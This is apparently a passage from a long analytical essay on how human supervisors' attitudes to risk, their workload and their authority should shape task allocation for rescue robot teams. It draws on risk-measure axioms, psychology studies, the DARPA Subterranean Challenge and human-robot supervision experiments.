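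| Axiom | Meaning | Cumulative weighting | Separate weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | A plan that costs at least as much in every case is at least as risky. | Keeps | Can break |
| Translation invariance | A certain extra cost raises the risk by exactly that cost. | Keeps | Can break |
| Positive homogeneity | Doubling every cost doubles the risk. | Keeps | Keeps |
| Subadditivity | Two robots together are no riskier than the sum of their separate risks. | Can break | Can break |
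| Comonotone additivity | If two costs always rise and fall together, combining them does not reduce the risk. | Keeps | Can break |
| Law invariance | Plans with the same chances of the same costs are equally risky. | Keeps | Keeps |

Weighting each outcome's probability separately can produce absurd choices. Suppose one plan will cost exactly 100 and another is equally likely to cost any whole number from 90 to 99. The second plan always costs less. With α at 0.75 and β at 1, however, a supervisor gives each 10% chance a weight of about 0.154, so she rates the second plan at about 146 and rejects it.

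Cumulative weighting prevents this but can still break subadditivity. Suppose two robots each have an independent 50% chance of a breakdown that costs $10,000. With the same parameters, the supervisor would ask for a deposit of $4,678 for either robot alone, or $9,357 for two separate missions, but $9,539 if they went together. She would treat the joint mission as riskier than two separate ones, even though one robot might make up for the other's failure. *Submodular risk measures* (2026) explains that such a measure is subadditive only if the weighting function is concave, so that each further increase in probability adds no more weight than the one before. Prelec's function is concave throughout if α is 1 and β is no more than 1, but *Dual Moments and Risk Attitudes* (2016) cites "ample experimental evidence" that people's weighting is not concave throughout.

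Engineers' formulas can fail the same test. Majumdar and Pavone compare a controller with equally likely costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to one with costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first is never worse, but a planner that minimizes the average plus the variance picks the second, because it scores 3.44 and the first scores 3.75. This counts against μ − λσ² whether a supervisor or a designer sets λ.

The axioms still allow a wide range of attitudes to risk. For the damaged building, with a robot worth 20 points, a planner that uses the average or the worst case will choose the bolder Plan B, while one that uses the CVaR of the worst third of cases will choose Plan A. All three measures satisfy the six axioms. Majumdar and Pavone accept that the choice among such measures depends on the agency's "attitude towards risk", and suggest learning a measure from people's judgements, provided that it satisfies the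 axioms. The software could then adopt a supervisor's caution without her inconsistencies.

### The attitude in the design

Supporters of the other views can reply that a risk-adaptive planner still depends on a human judgement about risk, because someone has to choose the requirement, the reward and the measure of success. By maximising the chance of lifting 10 units, the planner treats a team that can lift 9.9 as no better than one that can lift nothing. If the harm instead grows with the shortfall, the steady team is the better choice, because its average shortfall is 1.1 units, compared with 2.8 for the variable team. The task description specifies 10 units in both cases, so the choice of team depends on how bad someone considers a near miss to be.

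Choosing a requirement can also have the same effect as choosing a level of confidence. In Ponda and colleagues' drone planner, a person sets the required probability of success instead of the requirement. Applied to the two lifting teams, that method would choose the variable team at any required probability below about 37%, just as the risk-adaptive planner chooses it at any requirement above 9.33 units.

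The rule for combining tasks also involves a judgement. Suppose one allocation gives each of two tasks a 0.60 chance of success and another gives them chances of 0.95 and 0.55. The risk-adaptive planner chooses the first because its weakest task is more likely to succeed. The second has a better chance of completing both tasks (0.52 against 0.36) and of completing at least one (0.98 against 0.84). A supervisor might reasonably prefer the second, especially if the task with the 0.95 chance was a rescue and the other was clearing debris.

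Ravichandar's own later work lets the user set the acceptable risk directly. *Risk-Tolerant Task Allocation and Scheduling in Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Team* (Park, Messing and colleagues, 2023), which Ravichandar co-authored, describes a planner that finishes the mission as quickly as possible while keeping the chance of missing a task's requirements below a "user-specified threshold". Planning for both success and speed requires a judgement about how much delay a better chance of success is worth, and the task's requirements alone do not provide it.

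The reply shows that the task cannot always settle how much risk to take, but it is weak for some tasks. A concrete slab has a definite weight, and a team either lifts it or does not. If nothing else matters, everyone who wants the slab lifted should choose the team with the better chance, however cautious or bold they are. Even a supervisor who follows Prelec's function will do so, because the function always gives a higher probability more weight. A planner can then ignore her attitude to risk without substituting anyone else's.

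Dangerous missions usually have more than two possible outcomes. Suppose the slab needs 10 units of strength and will crush any team that can lift less than 4. The variable team has a 31% chance of lifting the slab and a 16% chance of being destroyed, while the steady team has a 16% chance of lifting it and almost no chance of being destroyed. A risk-neutral supervisor would send the variable team if the harm from losing it were less than about 94% of the value of lifting the slab. A more cautious supervisor would set a lower limit on that harm, and the properties of the slab don't determine which supervisor the planner should follow.

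## Whose attitude to risk should count, and whether it is stable

Planning around someone's attitude to risk works only if that attitude stays the same for as long as the plan is in use. A supervisor who sets a joint survival limit of 0.70 at eight in the morning may want a different limit by noon, when a robot may have broken down and two people may be missing. Software that learns from her suggestions also depends on her attitude staying the same. Live supervision avoids this problem because she can judge each assignment as it comes up, but then nobody knows in advance how much danger she will accept for the team.

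### Measuring one person's attitude

Psychologists measure risk preference in three main ways. They ask people how willing they are to take risks, ask how often they do risky things such as smoking or gambling, or have them choose between gambles in a behavioural task. If each person had a single, steady attitude to risk, all three methods would rank people in much the same order, and that order would change little over months.

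For *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (2017), Frey, Pedroni and colleagues gave 39 such measures to 1,507 healthy adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin. On average, participants' stated willingness to take risks correlated at only 0.06 with their choices in the behavioural tasks, and the tasks correlated at 0.08 with one another. If scores are normally distributed, someone in the more cautious half on one task has about a 53% chance of being in the more cautious half on another, compared with 50% if the tasks were unrelated.

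Six months later, 109 of the participants repeated the measures. The average correlation between their first and second scores was 0.68 for stated willingness, 0.65 for risky activities and 0.46 for the behavioural tasks. The correlation was 0.85 for a general factor, a single score summarising what the measures have in common. On the same assumption about the scores, 82% of the people in the cautious half on the general factor would still be in that half after six months, compared with 65% on a typical behavioural task.

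Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, found a similar pattern in 33 long-running surveys with 358 measures and 579,114 respondents. They estimated that reliability, the share of the differences between people that is not random error, averaged 0.61 for stated willingness to take risks and 0.25 for behavioural tasks. The average correlation between any two measures was 0.17, and poor reliability explained very little of the disagreement between measures.

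The most stable measures come from general questions, but an answer such as "I am fairly willing to take risks" does not determine whether a planner's limit should be 0.70 or 0.80. Choices between gambles can produce such a number, and the methods that learn from a supervisor's choices rely on similar data, but behavioural tasks are the least stable measures and agree poorly with one another. Asking more questions may not solve the problem. Bagaïni and colleagues found that longer measures were more reliable, but Frey and colleagues gained little stability by combining several lottery tasks into one score.

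The retests took place months or years apart, however, and a supervisor's attitude could hold steady for a mission of a few hours even if it drifts over a year. But a correlation measures only whether people keep their positions relative to one another. If every supervisor became equally bolder after the first rescue, the correlation would be perfect even though all their stored limits would be out of date.

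Mistakes can also look like a change in attitude. Suppose a cautious supervisor always means to choose the safer of two plans but picks the wrong one 20% of the time when she is tired. Each error makes her look bolder than she is. *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* (2022), a meta-analysis, reports that most tasks used to measure risk-taking have this problem, so researchers often mistake random choices for a taste for risk. Software that learned from a supervisor's late-night suggestions could also mistake her errors for a taste for risk.

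### Stated odds and experience

Planning software gives the supervisor a survival probability as a number, and during the mission she also sees which robots come back. Psychologists have found that people often choose differently when they read the odds than when they learn them from experience, a difference known as the description–experience gap. People who read the odds tend to give rare events too much weight, while people who learn from experience tend to give them too little.

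Small samples are part of the reason. If a robot is lost in 5% of runs, there is a 60% chance that the first ten runs will all be safe. A supervisor who relied only on what she had seen would conclude that the task was harmless. She might therefore be too cautious at the start of a mission, when she has only the printed figure of 0.95, and too bold after ten safe runs. A model fitted to her answers in an office, where she read the odds from a screen, could fail to predict her choices in the field.

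The wording of the odds may matter too. Ubaldino de Souza, Ponzoni Carvalho Chanel and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Human Operator's Decisions Based on Prospect Theory*, had people make decisions with limited time and incomplete information in two robot missions, one to search for and rescue people and one to collect rock samples on Mars. They framed the choices either positively or negatively. An interface designer must also choose a framing, because "a 70% chance of returning" and "a 30% chance of being lost" describe the same odds. If supervisors respond differently to the two phrases, the attitude to risk that the software records will partly reflect the designer's wording.

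### People working with robots

The most direct recent evidence on individual differences comes from a small laboratory experiment. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, asked ten people to move a robot's handle to a target 25 centimetres away within half a second. The robot would either help them or push the handle sideways, and a screen showed the probability of a push, from 10% to 90%. Before each attempt, participants could relax or make the effort to brace against a push.

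Five participants braced more often as the probability of a push rose. The other five nearly always braced, even at 10%. Lin and colleagues call the second group strongly risk-averse, but their fitted model suggests that the groups may simply have differed in how much they minded the effort of bracing. The model values success at 1 and failure at −1, and subtracts a penalty for bracing, estimated for each person. A risk-neutral person should brace whenever the probability of a push is more than half that penalty. For the five who nearly always braced, the estimated penalty was 0.01, the lowest value the researchers allowed, so even a risk-neutral person would brace against a 1% chance of a push. For the others it ranged from 1.14 to 1.55, so a risk-neutral person would brace only above a probability of between 57% and 78%. One participant gave another reason: "I trust myself more than the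 robot, so I always compensate in advance."

Lin and colleagues also infer that the first group misjudged extreme probabilities, because these participants braced in fewer than 10% of attempts when the chance of a push was 10%, and several braced in more than 90% of attempts when the chance was 90%. But how often people brace need not match the chance of a push. Someone who judged the probabilities perfectly might never brace when the chance was 10% and always brace when it was 90%.

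The model uses the same Prelec weighting function as Shi and Sukhatme's planner. When Lin and colleagues changed the fitting procedure's starting values, the estimates of α and β changed considerably, which they attribute to the small amount of data. Each participant completed ten blocks of trials with at least ten attempts in each. A supervisor on a real mission might correct an allocation only a few times, so software would have even less data to learn from.

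Some participants said they based their decisions on earlier attempts, and some who always braced in later blocks did not always do so in their first. They may have been learning about the task, even though the screen had already shown them the probability.

### Learning from safe returns

A supervisor who becomes bolder during a mission may have learned something too. Suppose she starts by estimating a robot's chance of surviving a certain kind of run at 0.70, and trusts that estimate as much as if she had seen ten runs, seven of them safe. If the next five runs all end safely, she has 12 safe runs out of 15 and should raise her estimate to 0.80.

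In the damaged building, this would be enough to change the plan. The chance that both robots return under Plan B rises from 0.665 to 0.76, so the plan now meets a limit of 0.70. If a robot is worth 30 points, a risk-neutral supervisor would also switch to Plan B, which now averages 8.5 points, compared with 7 for Plan A. The supervisor would now send a robot into the collapsed wing when an hour earlier she would have kept it out, even though her limit, her values and her attitude to risk have not changed.

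How far she should update depends on how much evidence her first estimate was based on. If it had the weight of 50 runs, five safe ones would raise it only to 0.73. A supervisor who jumps from 0.70 to 0.95 after five safe runs is giving her original estimate no more weight than a single run. Even if the true chance of a safe run is still 0.70, five in a row will be safe about one time in six. The runs also have to be comparable, since she can learn very little about the collapsed wing from five safe trips through the intact one.

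Good luck can distort people's judgement in another way. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes an experiment by Walmsley and Gilbey in which pilots judged other pilots' decisions to fly more harshly when the flight ended in a crash than when it ended safely, although the information available before take-off was the same. Walmsley and Gilbey worry that pilots who fly in bad weather and land safely will see their decisions as wise and discount the risk next time. A supervisor could make the same mistake after sending a robot into a building if, by luck, it got out five minutes before the roof collapsed.

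Software could help distinguish learning from a change of attitude by asking the supervisor to estimate the survival probability after every few runs. If her estimate rises about as much as the record justifies and her allocations stay within her old limit, the software should update the survival probability and leave the risk parameters unchanged. If her estimate rises much more than that, reminding her how few runs she has seen would be more useful than making the planner accept more risk. If she becomes bolder while her estimate stays at 0.70, either her values or her attitude to risk has changed.

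### When robots take the place of people

People might accept more danger for a robot than for a human rescuer. The closest evidence comes from military surveys. *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* reports a 2016 experiment by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Respondents read that their military wanted to send aircraft into disputed territory, where an enemy had a 50% chance of shooting them down. Half read about drones and half about crewed aircraft. In all three groups (259 members of the American public, 263 members of the Indian public and 656 people recruited as experts), a larger share approved of sending drones than of sending crewed aircraft.

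The size of the difference is uncertain. CNAS puts the American public's approval at almost 52% for drones and writes that it "dropped by 10 percent" for crewed aircraft. But it describes a gap of 27 percentage points on another question as much smaller, so "by" may be a mistake for "to".

Either way, the result does not show that people's attitude to risk changes when robots are involved. The possible losses differed even though the odds were the same, and even a risk-neutral person would accept a 50% chance of losing a machine more readily than a 50% chance of losing a crew. The respondents' reactions to an actual loss fit this explanation. Among the American public, 64% approved of shooting down the enemy's next aircraft after a crewed plane was lost, but only 23% after a drone was lost. Lin-Greenberg (2018), in *Wargame of Drones*, likewise argues that drones make countries use force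 more often but help to limit escalation.

Remote pilots' own safety is never at stake. *Remote pilots and 'shared fates'*, an article in the Royal Aeronautical Society's magazine AEROSPACE, reports that they manoeuvre less aggressively when a ground station lets them feel the aircraft's motion. This may make them more cautious by giving them a sense of sharing the aircraft's fate. But they can also feel how hard the aircraft is turning, so they may just be better informed about the danger.

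No comparable experiment on rescue robots seems to exist. Researchers would need to give supervisors the same search with the same odds, and tell some that a robot would carry it out and others that a firefighter would. They would also have to ask the supervisors how much each loss would matter to them. Otherwise, as with the military surveys, researchers could not separate the supervisors' attitude to risk from the value they place on what might be lost.

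### Who may accept the risk

At least four parties have an interest in how much danger a robot is exposed to: the operator who watches it, the incident commander, the organisation that owns it and the people awaiting rescue. US emergency services use the Incident Command System, which makes the incident commander responsible for the whole operation and allows a safety officer to stop unsafe acts. Under US military safety rules, the more serious the risk, the more senior the official who can accept it. Such rules determine who may accept a risk, but not how cautious that person should be. Seniority does not guarantee good judgement either. Roberts, Wernstedt and colleagues (2019), in *The Emergency Manager as Risk Manager*, point out that emergency managers have the same decision biases as other experts and must work within institutional constraints.

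The owner often has reason to be bolder than the operator. With a robot worth 20 points and the utility curve used earlier, u(x) = 1 − e^(−x/20), a supervisor preferred Plan A even though Plan B averaged one point more. An agency with a large fleet and many missions might tolerate losses ten times as large. On the curve u(x) = 1 − e^(−x/200), Plan B is worth as much as a guaranteed 8.7 points and Plan A 7.9, so the agency would choose Plan B. If its missions were planned with the supervisor's curve, the agency would lose an average of one point in every such building. The owner may instead have reason to be more cautious than the operator when it has lent out a robot it cannot replace.

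People awaiting rescue bear much of the harm caused by caution, but nobody can ask them what they would prefer. Someone trapped in a collapsed wing would presumably want the robot to come in at almost any risk to the machine, while someone trapped in the next building needs it to survive so that it can reach them too. Their interests conflict even if their attitudes to risk are identical, so a planner cannot simply adopt the attitude of "the victims", and a commander has to weigh one group's chances against the other's.

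Software that learns from people's choices can also shift this authority by accident. If it learned from the interventions of drone operators like those Ramchurn and colleagues describe, the operators' tolerance for risk would gradually replace the tactical commander's without anyone approving the change. The agency could prevent this by having the commander set a limit on risk and letting the software learn only which plans the operators prefer within that limit.

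### When supervisors disagree

Two supervisors who disagree about a fact can do better together than either would alone. Nguyen, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *Group Decision-Making in Robot Teleoperation*, had 100 people drive two simulated robots through a narrow gap, pick the one that responded faster and rate their confidence from 1 to 4. They then formed 3,160 virtual pairs from the 80 participants who met their standards. When the members of a pair disagreed, the more confident answer was right more often than the better individual's answer. Each participant appears in 79 pairs, so the result is less certain than the reported p-value (below 0.0001) suggests.

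Always following the more confident person works only if people's confidence reflects their accuracy. Pairs in which both members judged their own accuracy poorly did worse with this rule than the better member did alone. Confidence also varies between professions. In a simulated cargo flight with 60 participants, *UAS Operators* found that professional pilots and video game players were more confident in their decisions than private pilots, so the rule would tend to favour the first two groups.

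More importantly, there is a right answer to which robot responds faster, but not to how much expected gain a person should give up for safety. If the confidence rule were applied to attitudes to risk, whoever felt most strongly would make the decision.

Averaging the supervisors' views sounds fairer, but it can produce a plan that neither wants. Suppose two risk-neutral supervisors are responsible for the damaged building. One thinks that a robot has a 0.90 chance of surviving the collapsed wing and values each robot at 60 points. The other puts the chance at 0.50 but values a robot at only 12. All the other figures are as before:

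| | Survival in the collapsed wing | Value of a robot | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First supervisor | 0.90 | 60 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Second supervisor | 0.50 | 12 | 8.8 | 9.4 |
| Average of their views | 0.70 | 36 | 6.4 | 3.4 |

Both supervisors prefer Plan B, but a planner that averages their estimates and values chooses Plan A. Their agreement is also a somewhat doubtful reason to choose Plan B, since at least one of them must be wrong about the danger. If they shared their evidence and agreed on an estimate of 0.70, the first would switch to Plan A, but the second would still prefer Plan B. They would then disagree only about what a robot is worth, which its owner should decide.

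Shift changes create a similar problem for learned models. If one supervisor suggests Plan B in the morning and another suggests Plan A for an identical building in the afternoon, Shi and Sukhatme's planner would need a value of α below about 0.407 for the first and above it for the second. Software that treated both suggestions as one person's would switch back and forth. It could keep a separate model for each supervisor, but then the danger a robot faced would depend on who was on duty. An agency could avoid this by setting one limit for every shift, but some supervisors would find it too strict or too loose.

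## How many robots one person can supervise, and in what role

Even after an agency decides whose attitude to risk should govern a mission, that person may not have time to apply it. A supervisor's influence on the plan depends on how many robots she oversees and what input the software requires from her before a robot moves.

### Four roles

Engineers often describe the division of work between people and machines as a scale that runs from manual control to full autonomy. For task allocation, four roles on that scale matter most:

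| Supervisor's role | Who proposes an assignment | What happens if she is silent | Where her attitude to risk enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigns every task | The supervisor | Robots finish their orders, then wait | In every assignment |
| Approves proposals | The software | Nothing new starts | In every approval, but only among the options on offer |
| Can veto within a time limit | The software | The proposal takes effect | In her vetoes and in the length of the time limit |
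| Sets goals and limits, and handles exceptions | The software, within her limits | Robots carry on within the limits | In the limits and in the definition of an exception |

Warning software usually assists a supervisor in the first role, while a risk limit set in advance belongs to the last role. *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2010) calls the second role management by consent.

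The third column matters because a supervisor's silence may have nothing to do with her judgement. Suppose she has 30 seconds to veto each proposal but spends half her time on other robots, in uninterrupted two-minute stretches. More than a third of the proposals will take effect before she looks at them. The log will record that she let them pass, and software that learns from her choices could treat her as willing to accept risks she never saw.

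### The basic estimate of capacity

Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, review several ways to estimate how many robots one person can control. The simplest, which they credit to Olsen and Goodrich, is:

number of robots = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its expected performance drops below a chosen threshold. Interaction time is how long the supervisor needs to understand the robot's situation, decide what it should do and tell it. If the neglect time is ten minutes and the interaction time is two, the supervisor can help five other robots while the first works alone, so she can supervise six in all.

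The choice of threshold can reflect a supervisor's attitude to risk, and a cautious supervisor needs a smaller team than a bold one who works just as fast. Suppose an unattended robot has a 1% chance per minute of getting into serious trouble. A supervisor who accepts a 10% chance of trouble can leave each robot for about ten and a half minutes and look after six. One who accepts only a 5% chance must return after about five minutes and can look after three.

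### Waiting, lost awareness and switching

The formula assumes that only one robot needs help at a time. In practice, two may need it at once, and one has to wait. A robot may also sit idle because the supervisor has lost track of it. A modified formula adds the average wait to the interaction time. In the example, a two-minute wait lowers the estimate from six robots to 3.5. Switching between robots also takes time. Without any waiting, a supervisor who spent an extra half minute deciding which robot to help next could manage only five.

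Crandall and Cummings tested the estimates with 12 people who directed teams of two, four, six or eight simulated robots. The robots had eight minutes to collect objects from a maze before it "blew up" with everything left inside. Participants scored a point for each object collected and lost one for each robot still in the maze. The number of objects collected stopped rising at six robots, and teams of six and eight lost significantly more robots than teams of two and four. Scores were highest with four to six robots. Participants also became worse at choosing which robot to help next as the teams grew.

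None of the four methods that Crandall and Cummings examined predicted this range consistently. The simple formula gave higher estimates when the measurements came from larger teams. People with two robots kept interfering with them, which shortened the neglect time, while people with eight sent them deeper into the maze and left them alone. Adding waiting time to the formula made the estimates more consistent but too low. An agency that measures these times in a trial with two robots could therefore badly misjudge how many its supervisors can handle.

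The best team size also depends on how much a robot is worth. If the penalty for losing one had been five points instead of one, the larger teams' extra losses would have lowered their scores more, and a smaller team might have scored best.

In a similar study with 16 people, Crandall and colleagues looked at why larger teams did worse. Participants with eight robots could have left some outside, but only three did. Most sent in more robots than could collect anything, then ran out of time to get them out. Many of the losses were probably mistakes in dividing attention rather than signs of a taste for risk. When the researchers varied the relative value of robots and objects in a computer model, they found no schedule that did better than the one they had calculated for equal values. That schedule sent in just enough robots for each to bring something out, which protected both the robots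 and the score.

Crandall and colleagues then tested software that used this schedule to help 12 people supervise eight robots each. In one version the software chose the next robot, in another it only highlighted a suggestion, and in a third people chose unaided. The model had predicted a gain of nearly three points from following the schedule, but scores did not differ significantly between the versions. When the software chose, each interaction took about 1.6 seconds longer than when people chose for themselves, partly because they had to work out what the selected robot was doing. Crandall and colleagues conclude that such software should guide operators and not dictate to them, although a test with 12 people and no clear difference in scores is weak support for either approach.

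The second study also showed how easily capacity estimates can become inaccurate. A computer upgrade had made the mouse's scroll wheel more sensitive, which cut the average visual search time from 20 seconds to 15 and raised performance enough to make the model's predictions wrong.

### Interruptions and shared teams

Supervisors also have to answer messages, talk to colleagues and deal with faults. In *On the Impact of Interruptions During Multi-Robot Supervision Tasks*, Dahiya, Cai and colleagues (2023) asked 39 people to watch recorded video from either four or nine robots and report any that stopped, drove in circles or turned from side to side. Each person did this under three conditions, for two minutes each: without interruptions, with interruptions to answer questions about a possible fault, and with interruptions to retype a message to a colleague.

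People who watched nine robots reported a smaller share of the faults and took longer to notice them. Interruptions had no significant effect on either measure, but participants reported a higher workload when they were interrupted, especially when they had to retype messages.

Interruptions may still harm the robots. If a fault began during an interruption, Dahiya and colleagues started timing the response only when the person returned to the video. They therefore measured how quickly people recovered their concentration, but not how long a robot waited while the person was away. For a robot stuck in a burning building, that wait could matter more than the recovery time.

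A second supervisor can help, but the two then have to divide the work. In Patel and Pinciroli's (2019) *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*, 14 pairs of students used tablets or phones to direct eight real robots in a laboratory to push two objects across the floor and then place them precisely. In one condition, the first student could only move the objects towards their destination, and the second could only steer individual robots to finish the placement. In the other, both students could do everything and divide the work as they liked.

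With fixed roles, the two students differed significantly in how often they gave commands and how long they were active. The first student had little to do and felt less involved. When the students could choose their own roles, these differences were no longer significant. The fixed roles also restricted each student to one type of control, so the study cannot show whether the division of work or the restriction caused the imbalance.

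If both students gave a robot conflicting commands, it followed the most recent one, and Patel and Pinciroli left the students to settle the disagreement by talking. This was good enough for pushing boxes, but in a dangerous mission the same rule would let one supervisor send a robot into a collapsed wing moments after another had called it back. One of them would therefore need authority over that decision.

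The people in charge of a swarm can instead divide the work by type of decision. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* reports on field experiments for a US military programme in which a commander followed the mission without directing the robots, and an operator turned the mission plan into tactics.

A third person, whom *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) calls the swarm health engineer, monitored the communication network and the condition of individual robots.

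### The DARPA Subterranean Challenge

The largest public test of one person supervising a robot team was probably the Subterranean Challenge, a competition run by the US military research agency DARPA. Teams of robots searched tunnels, urban underground spaces and caves for objects such as helmets and backpacks. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) explains that only one person per team could communicate with the robots once they entered the course, a rule meant to make teams rely on autonomy. In the early rounds, the CERBERUS supervisor used different computers for different robots. For the final, the team put all the controls, maps and reports on a single computer.

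The runner-up, CSIRO Data61, gave its supervisor four levels of control: driving a robot remotely, giving it waypoints, directing its autonomous work and leaving it fully autonomous (*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, 2022). By default, the robots divided the tasks among themselves in an auction. Each robot based its bids on a task's cost and reward and on its own record of failures (Chen, O'Brien and colleagues, *Multi-modal User Interface for Multi-robot Control in Underground Environments*). The robots did not need approval, but the supervisor could create, cancel or reassign a task at any time.

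The supervisor could also mark a region as high or low priority. He used low priority to keep robots away from places he considered dangerous or unimportant. But priorities were absolute, so a robot always did a higher-priority task first, however small its reward. This made them a crude way to express an attitude to risk, because a robot with nothing else to do could still enter a low-priority tunnel, and a high priority would send it into danger ahead of safer tasks with lower priority. He also sometimes drew a region that did not fully cover the area he meant, and robots then chose tasks he had not intended.

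Another setting controlled how long a robot could stay out of contact before it had to bring its data back. A longer limit let robots explore further, but put more unreported discoveries at risk if one broke down.

In the final, the supervisor had four ground robots and two drones. He used waypoints to steer Bluey, a legged robot, away from a railway tunnel where it had tripped in preliminary runs. About 20 minutes into the 60-minute run, he lost contact with Bingo, the other legged robot, and later with Bluey as well. He sent Bear, a tracked robot, to act as a mobile relay and try to reach them. Bingo had fallen and could not get up, so Bear spent part of its journey trying to reach a robot that could no longer help the team. The supervisor may have had no way to tell a fallen robot from one that was out of range.

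The supervisor's role varied from robot to robot. Bear spent 72% of its time under his direct control, while Rat, the other tracked robot, spent 66% working on its own. The two robots with legs spent about 73% of their time on tasks that he had assigned or prioritised. He could give Bear so much attention only because the others needed less, and a single figure for how many robots he could supervise would not show this.

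### Intervening in the robots' own bidding

*Extending Consensus-based Task Allocation Algorithms with Bid Intercession to Foster Mixed-Initiative* (Guillet, Grand and colleagues, 2025) offers a more gradual way for an operator to intervene in an auction. She can replace a robot's bid with her own, which takes precedence because she has a higher rank. The auction then continues as usual.

In their example, three robots bid to deliver medical supplies after an earthquake. The ground robot bids 10 and two drones bid 8 and 6. The operator knows that the building is unstable and that the ground robot's weight could make it worse. She can raise one drone's bid to 11, which gives it the task, or multiply both drones' bids by ten, which gives the task to the drone with the higher bid. The larger the multiplier, the more her judgement counts. Any factor above 1.25 would give the task to a drone here,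 but with a small factor the ground robot would still win if it were much closer.

An override, like a suggested allocation, does not show whether the operator is correcting a belief, as she is here, or expressing her values or attitude to risk.

If contact is lost, the supervisor's last override stays in force because the robots lack the authority to change it. A drone with a failing battery could then keep a task it would otherwise have given up. An expiry time would prevent this, but the ground robot might then win the task and enter the unstable building.

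Guillet and colleagues tested the method in 880 simulated runs with four robots and 50 tasks. A program played the operator and could foresee which tasks would need a robot with special skills. When it intervened at every opportunity, delays on those specialised tasks fell by at least two-thirds, but delays in exploration often rose and the robots exchanged more messages. Total delay fell by 24% to 30% in the more balanced scenarios, but in the most unbalanced one the robots did better without the operator.

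The simulated operator never got tired, made mistakes or worried about losing a robot, so the results show the value of good information, not the effect of a person's attitude to risk. In a short companion paper, Guillet (2025) lists questions for further work: when people should intervene, how to avoid relying on them too much, and what happens when communication fails.

### Two operators and 17 robots

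*Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that prompts operators to confirm or correct plans at several stages. A large language model suggests how to carry out each task, and formal rules about the order of events exclude invalid sequences. Another program assigns the steps to robots while keeping uncertainty within a set limit. The operator can correct errors in the robots' perception, choose between plans, move tasks between robots or take direct control.

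The paper illustrates the system with two operators and 17 robots (seven aerial, five legged and five tracked), but the trials it describes in detail used different numbers. In a simulated chemical plant, one operator supervised 40 robots for 11 minutes. In a hardware trial, three operators supervised eight robots (two drones, four wheeled and two legged) for ten minutes in a model plant measuring 16 by 14 metres. These robots completed all eight tasks, with a motion-capture system helping them locate themselves.

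The simulation suggests that one person can supervise 40 robots, but the operator in it used the interface 140 times, or about once every five seconds. With physical robots, there were fewer than three robots per operator, and each operator intervened 16 times, or about once every 38 seconds. At either rate, an operator has little time to consider whether a robot should enter a dangerous place.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues also compared their system with fully manual planning. In the hardware trials, operators' workload ratings fell from 7.5 to 3.3. The evidence on stress is less clear because the paper is inconsistent. In the abstract, 49% is the reduction in physiological stress, but in the results section it is the reduction in workload ratings in a study with 18 volunteers, and the reduction in stress is 11.2%.

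The system also assumes continuous communication, which Chen, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic in many disasters. They suggest scheduled meetings where robots would exchange information, much like the rendezvous in the representative mission.

### Approval, delay and lost contact

Under the capacity formula, a supervisor who makes more of the decisions herself can supervise fewer robots. Suppose each robot needs a new task every ten minutes. If she takes two minutes to assign one, she can supervise at most six robots. If she takes 30 seconds to approve a proposal, the maximum rises to 21. If she sets limits in advance and spends two minutes on only one task in ten, it rises to 51. Time robots spend waiting for her would lower all three figures, but the differences would remain large.

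The supervisor of a larger team has less influence on each assignment. In 30 seconds she can reject an obviously reckless plan, but she has little time to look for a better one. With 51 robots, she sees only one assignment in ten, and her attitude to risk affects the rest only through the limits she set.

Requiring approval can also endanger a robot. Suppose a robot's route is blocked eight minutes beyond radio range, and it needs permission for a detour. Driving back to ask and returning takes 16 minutes. If the robot has a 0.98 chance of surviving the drive each way, asking carries about a 4% risk of losing it. If the detour itself carries a 2% risk, a supervisor who insists on approving it to protect the robot raises the total risk from 2% to about 6%.

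Once a robot is out of contact, it can follow only the instructions it already has, whatever the supervisor's role. Even a supervisor who approves every assignment must therefore decide before launch which detours the robot may take, how long it should look for a missing teammate and when it must return.

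## Whether supervisors' decisions make missions safer

Letting a supervisor influence the assignments takes time, and a robot may run extra risks while it waits for her answer or drives back to ask. The delay and added risk are easier to justify if her decisions make missions safer. A mission is safer if fewer people are harmed, more victims get help in time, or more robots return. Most experiments with supervisors measure other things, such as how fast people respond, how many points they score and how satisfied they are with the software.

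Even the three safety outcomes can conflict. In the damaged building, Plan B loses 0.25 more robots on average than Plan A, but it sends a robot into the collapsed wing, where a search is more valuable. Plan A would look safer in a study that counted lost robots, while Plan B might look better in one that counted people found. Speed is a poor substitute for either count. A faster mission helps a trapped person who is running out of air, but a supervisor can also gain speed by sending robots through places they should avoid.

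### Missions with and without an operator

The most direct evidence from real robots comes from the CSIRO Data61 team, the runner-up in the Subterranean Challenge. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* compares missions in which an operator could direct the robots with missions in which the robots worked alone. In 16 missions lasting ten hours in total, the robots searched for objects such as ropes and drills and for mannequins representing survivors.

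Teams with an operator found more items, covered more ground and went longer between safety-related events than teams without one. They also found their first item sooner, but responded more slowly to information from the robots. In routine conditions, the two kinds of team found similar numbers of items and covered similar amounts of ground, so the operator probably helped most when something unusual happened.

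These results favour having an operator, but they do not show that the benefit came from her attitude to risk. Operators intervened to send robots to promising areas and to guide them through places where the robots tended to make errors. Both depend on knowledge of the site and the robots, which a bold operator and a cautious one could have used equally well. A longer time between safety-related events also does not necessarily mean fewer lost robots, since one bad fall can do more damage than several minor collisions.

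The same paper also cites earlier research in which human operators contributed to more than half of robot failures. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often operators were in control. Operators who take over mainly in the most difficult places will be involved in many failures even if they prevent more than they cause.

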